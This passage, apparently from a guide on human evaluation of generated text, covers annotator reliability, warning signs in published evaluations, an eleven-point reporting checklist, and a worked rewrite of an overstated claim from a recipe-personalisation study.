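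Across 26 sets of results from 2023 to 2025, Belz and colleagues found that studies with more annotators tended to produce more similar scores when repeated. But three people checking texts for redundancy gave nearly the same scores each time, while counts of contradicted facts varied widely even with more than 130 people. The number of annotators can't fully explain the pattern, because in many of the most repeatable studies, annotators only had to choose between two or three answers. None of these experiments concerned personalised responses.

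When two human studies disagreed, the researchers had LLMs do the same task and checked which study the LLMs' answers matched. For scientific definitions, for example, the answers matched the original study. This is reasonable evidence about factual errors, but it would be much weaker evidence about taste, since LLMs can agree closely with each other and still differ from people. A third group of people would be a better tie-breaker.

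### Warning signs in a published evaluation

None of these signs proves that a result is wrong, but each makes it harder to know whether other people would agree.

- **The annotators are the authors.** They know what they hope to find, and they may share an unwritten idea of what the criteria mean. Okite and colleagues were their own annotators, and although their question was fairly narrow, outsiders could have read the instructions differently.
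- **Nobody can tell who gave which rating.** *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two LLM judges with nine annotators, but uses the human ratings only to construct an aggregate score. Readers can't see whether a judge matches all nine people or only some. Random codes such as P1 and P2 would protect the annotators' privacy and still allow every check in this section.
- **Only majority votes appear.** A vote of 3 to 2 and a vote of 5 to 0 then look the same.
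- **The paper offers agreement as proof of quality.** *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) does this with three undergraduates from one university, who supplied 10,800 ratings between them. They were checking answers against known correct ones, so taste hardly came into it.
- **A single pool supports a general claim.** "Users prefer A" needs more than five students, however many recipes they judged.

Papers often leave out details of their human evaluations. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers from language-processing conferences that used people to judge long generated texts. They found that 23 per cent didn't give the number of annotators, and the median among the rest was three annotators. Only 9 per cent reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals or tests, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size. The median paper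 reported seven of the 20 details the researchers looked for, even though they counted a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it.

### A reporting checklist

Mei and colleagues offer a model paragraph to show that the main details fit in a small space. (It also shows why authors should check the numbers. It gives 73 per cent agreement on yes-or-no questions, while their methods section gives 81.) The checklist below covers some of the same ground and adds what readers need to judge whether other annotators would agree:

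1. What is the claim, and which people is it about?
2. How many annotators took part, how did the researchers recruit and screen them, and were any of them authors?
3. Did they judge for themselves, for a described user or against a criterion? What was the exact question?
4. How many items, preferences and target users were there, and how many ratings did each item and each annotator contribute?
5. Whom or what did the researchers exclude, and did they set the rule before seeing the results?
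6. How did they count ties and combine disagreements?
7. What was the result for each annotator, and how far does it move when one is left out?
8. Does the interval treat annotators, prompts or both as samples?
9. How well did individuals agree before any majority vote?
10. Why was this number of annotators enough, and which relevant groups were missing?
11. Can other researchers get the individual ratings, with anonymous codes?

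Suppose the cooking team's first draft reads:

> Five annotators compared personalised recipes from A and B on 100 prompts. A won 57.2% of the 500 judgements (p = 0.001). Agreement was high, at 71%. This shows that users prefer A's personalised responses.

The draft gives the number of annotators, prompts and ratings, but not who the annotators were or what question they answered. When asked, the team explains that they were students judging on behalf of users who wanted short answers. None of them was an author, but none was a user either, and the claim is about users. The p-value treats the 500 ratings as independent. The agreement figure overstates how well the annotators agreed, because people with these five win rates would agree about half the time by chance, which makes kappa about 0.4.

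A version that fits the evidence would be:

> Five students from one university, none of them authors, judged the same 100 pairs of recipes. In each pair, they chose the recipe they thought would better suit a user who had asked for short answers. We allowed no ties and excluded nobody. The students chose system A's recipe in 72, 68, 55, 47 and 44% of pairs, an average of 57.2%. Leaving out any one student gives an average between 53.5 and 60.5%. With students as the unit of analysis, the 95% interval is 42 to 73%, so we cannot tell which system other students would choose. Agreement between pairs of students averaged 71% (kappa about 0.4). We chose five students because of cost and did not test whether the users themselves prefer either system. The individual ratings are available with anonymous codes.
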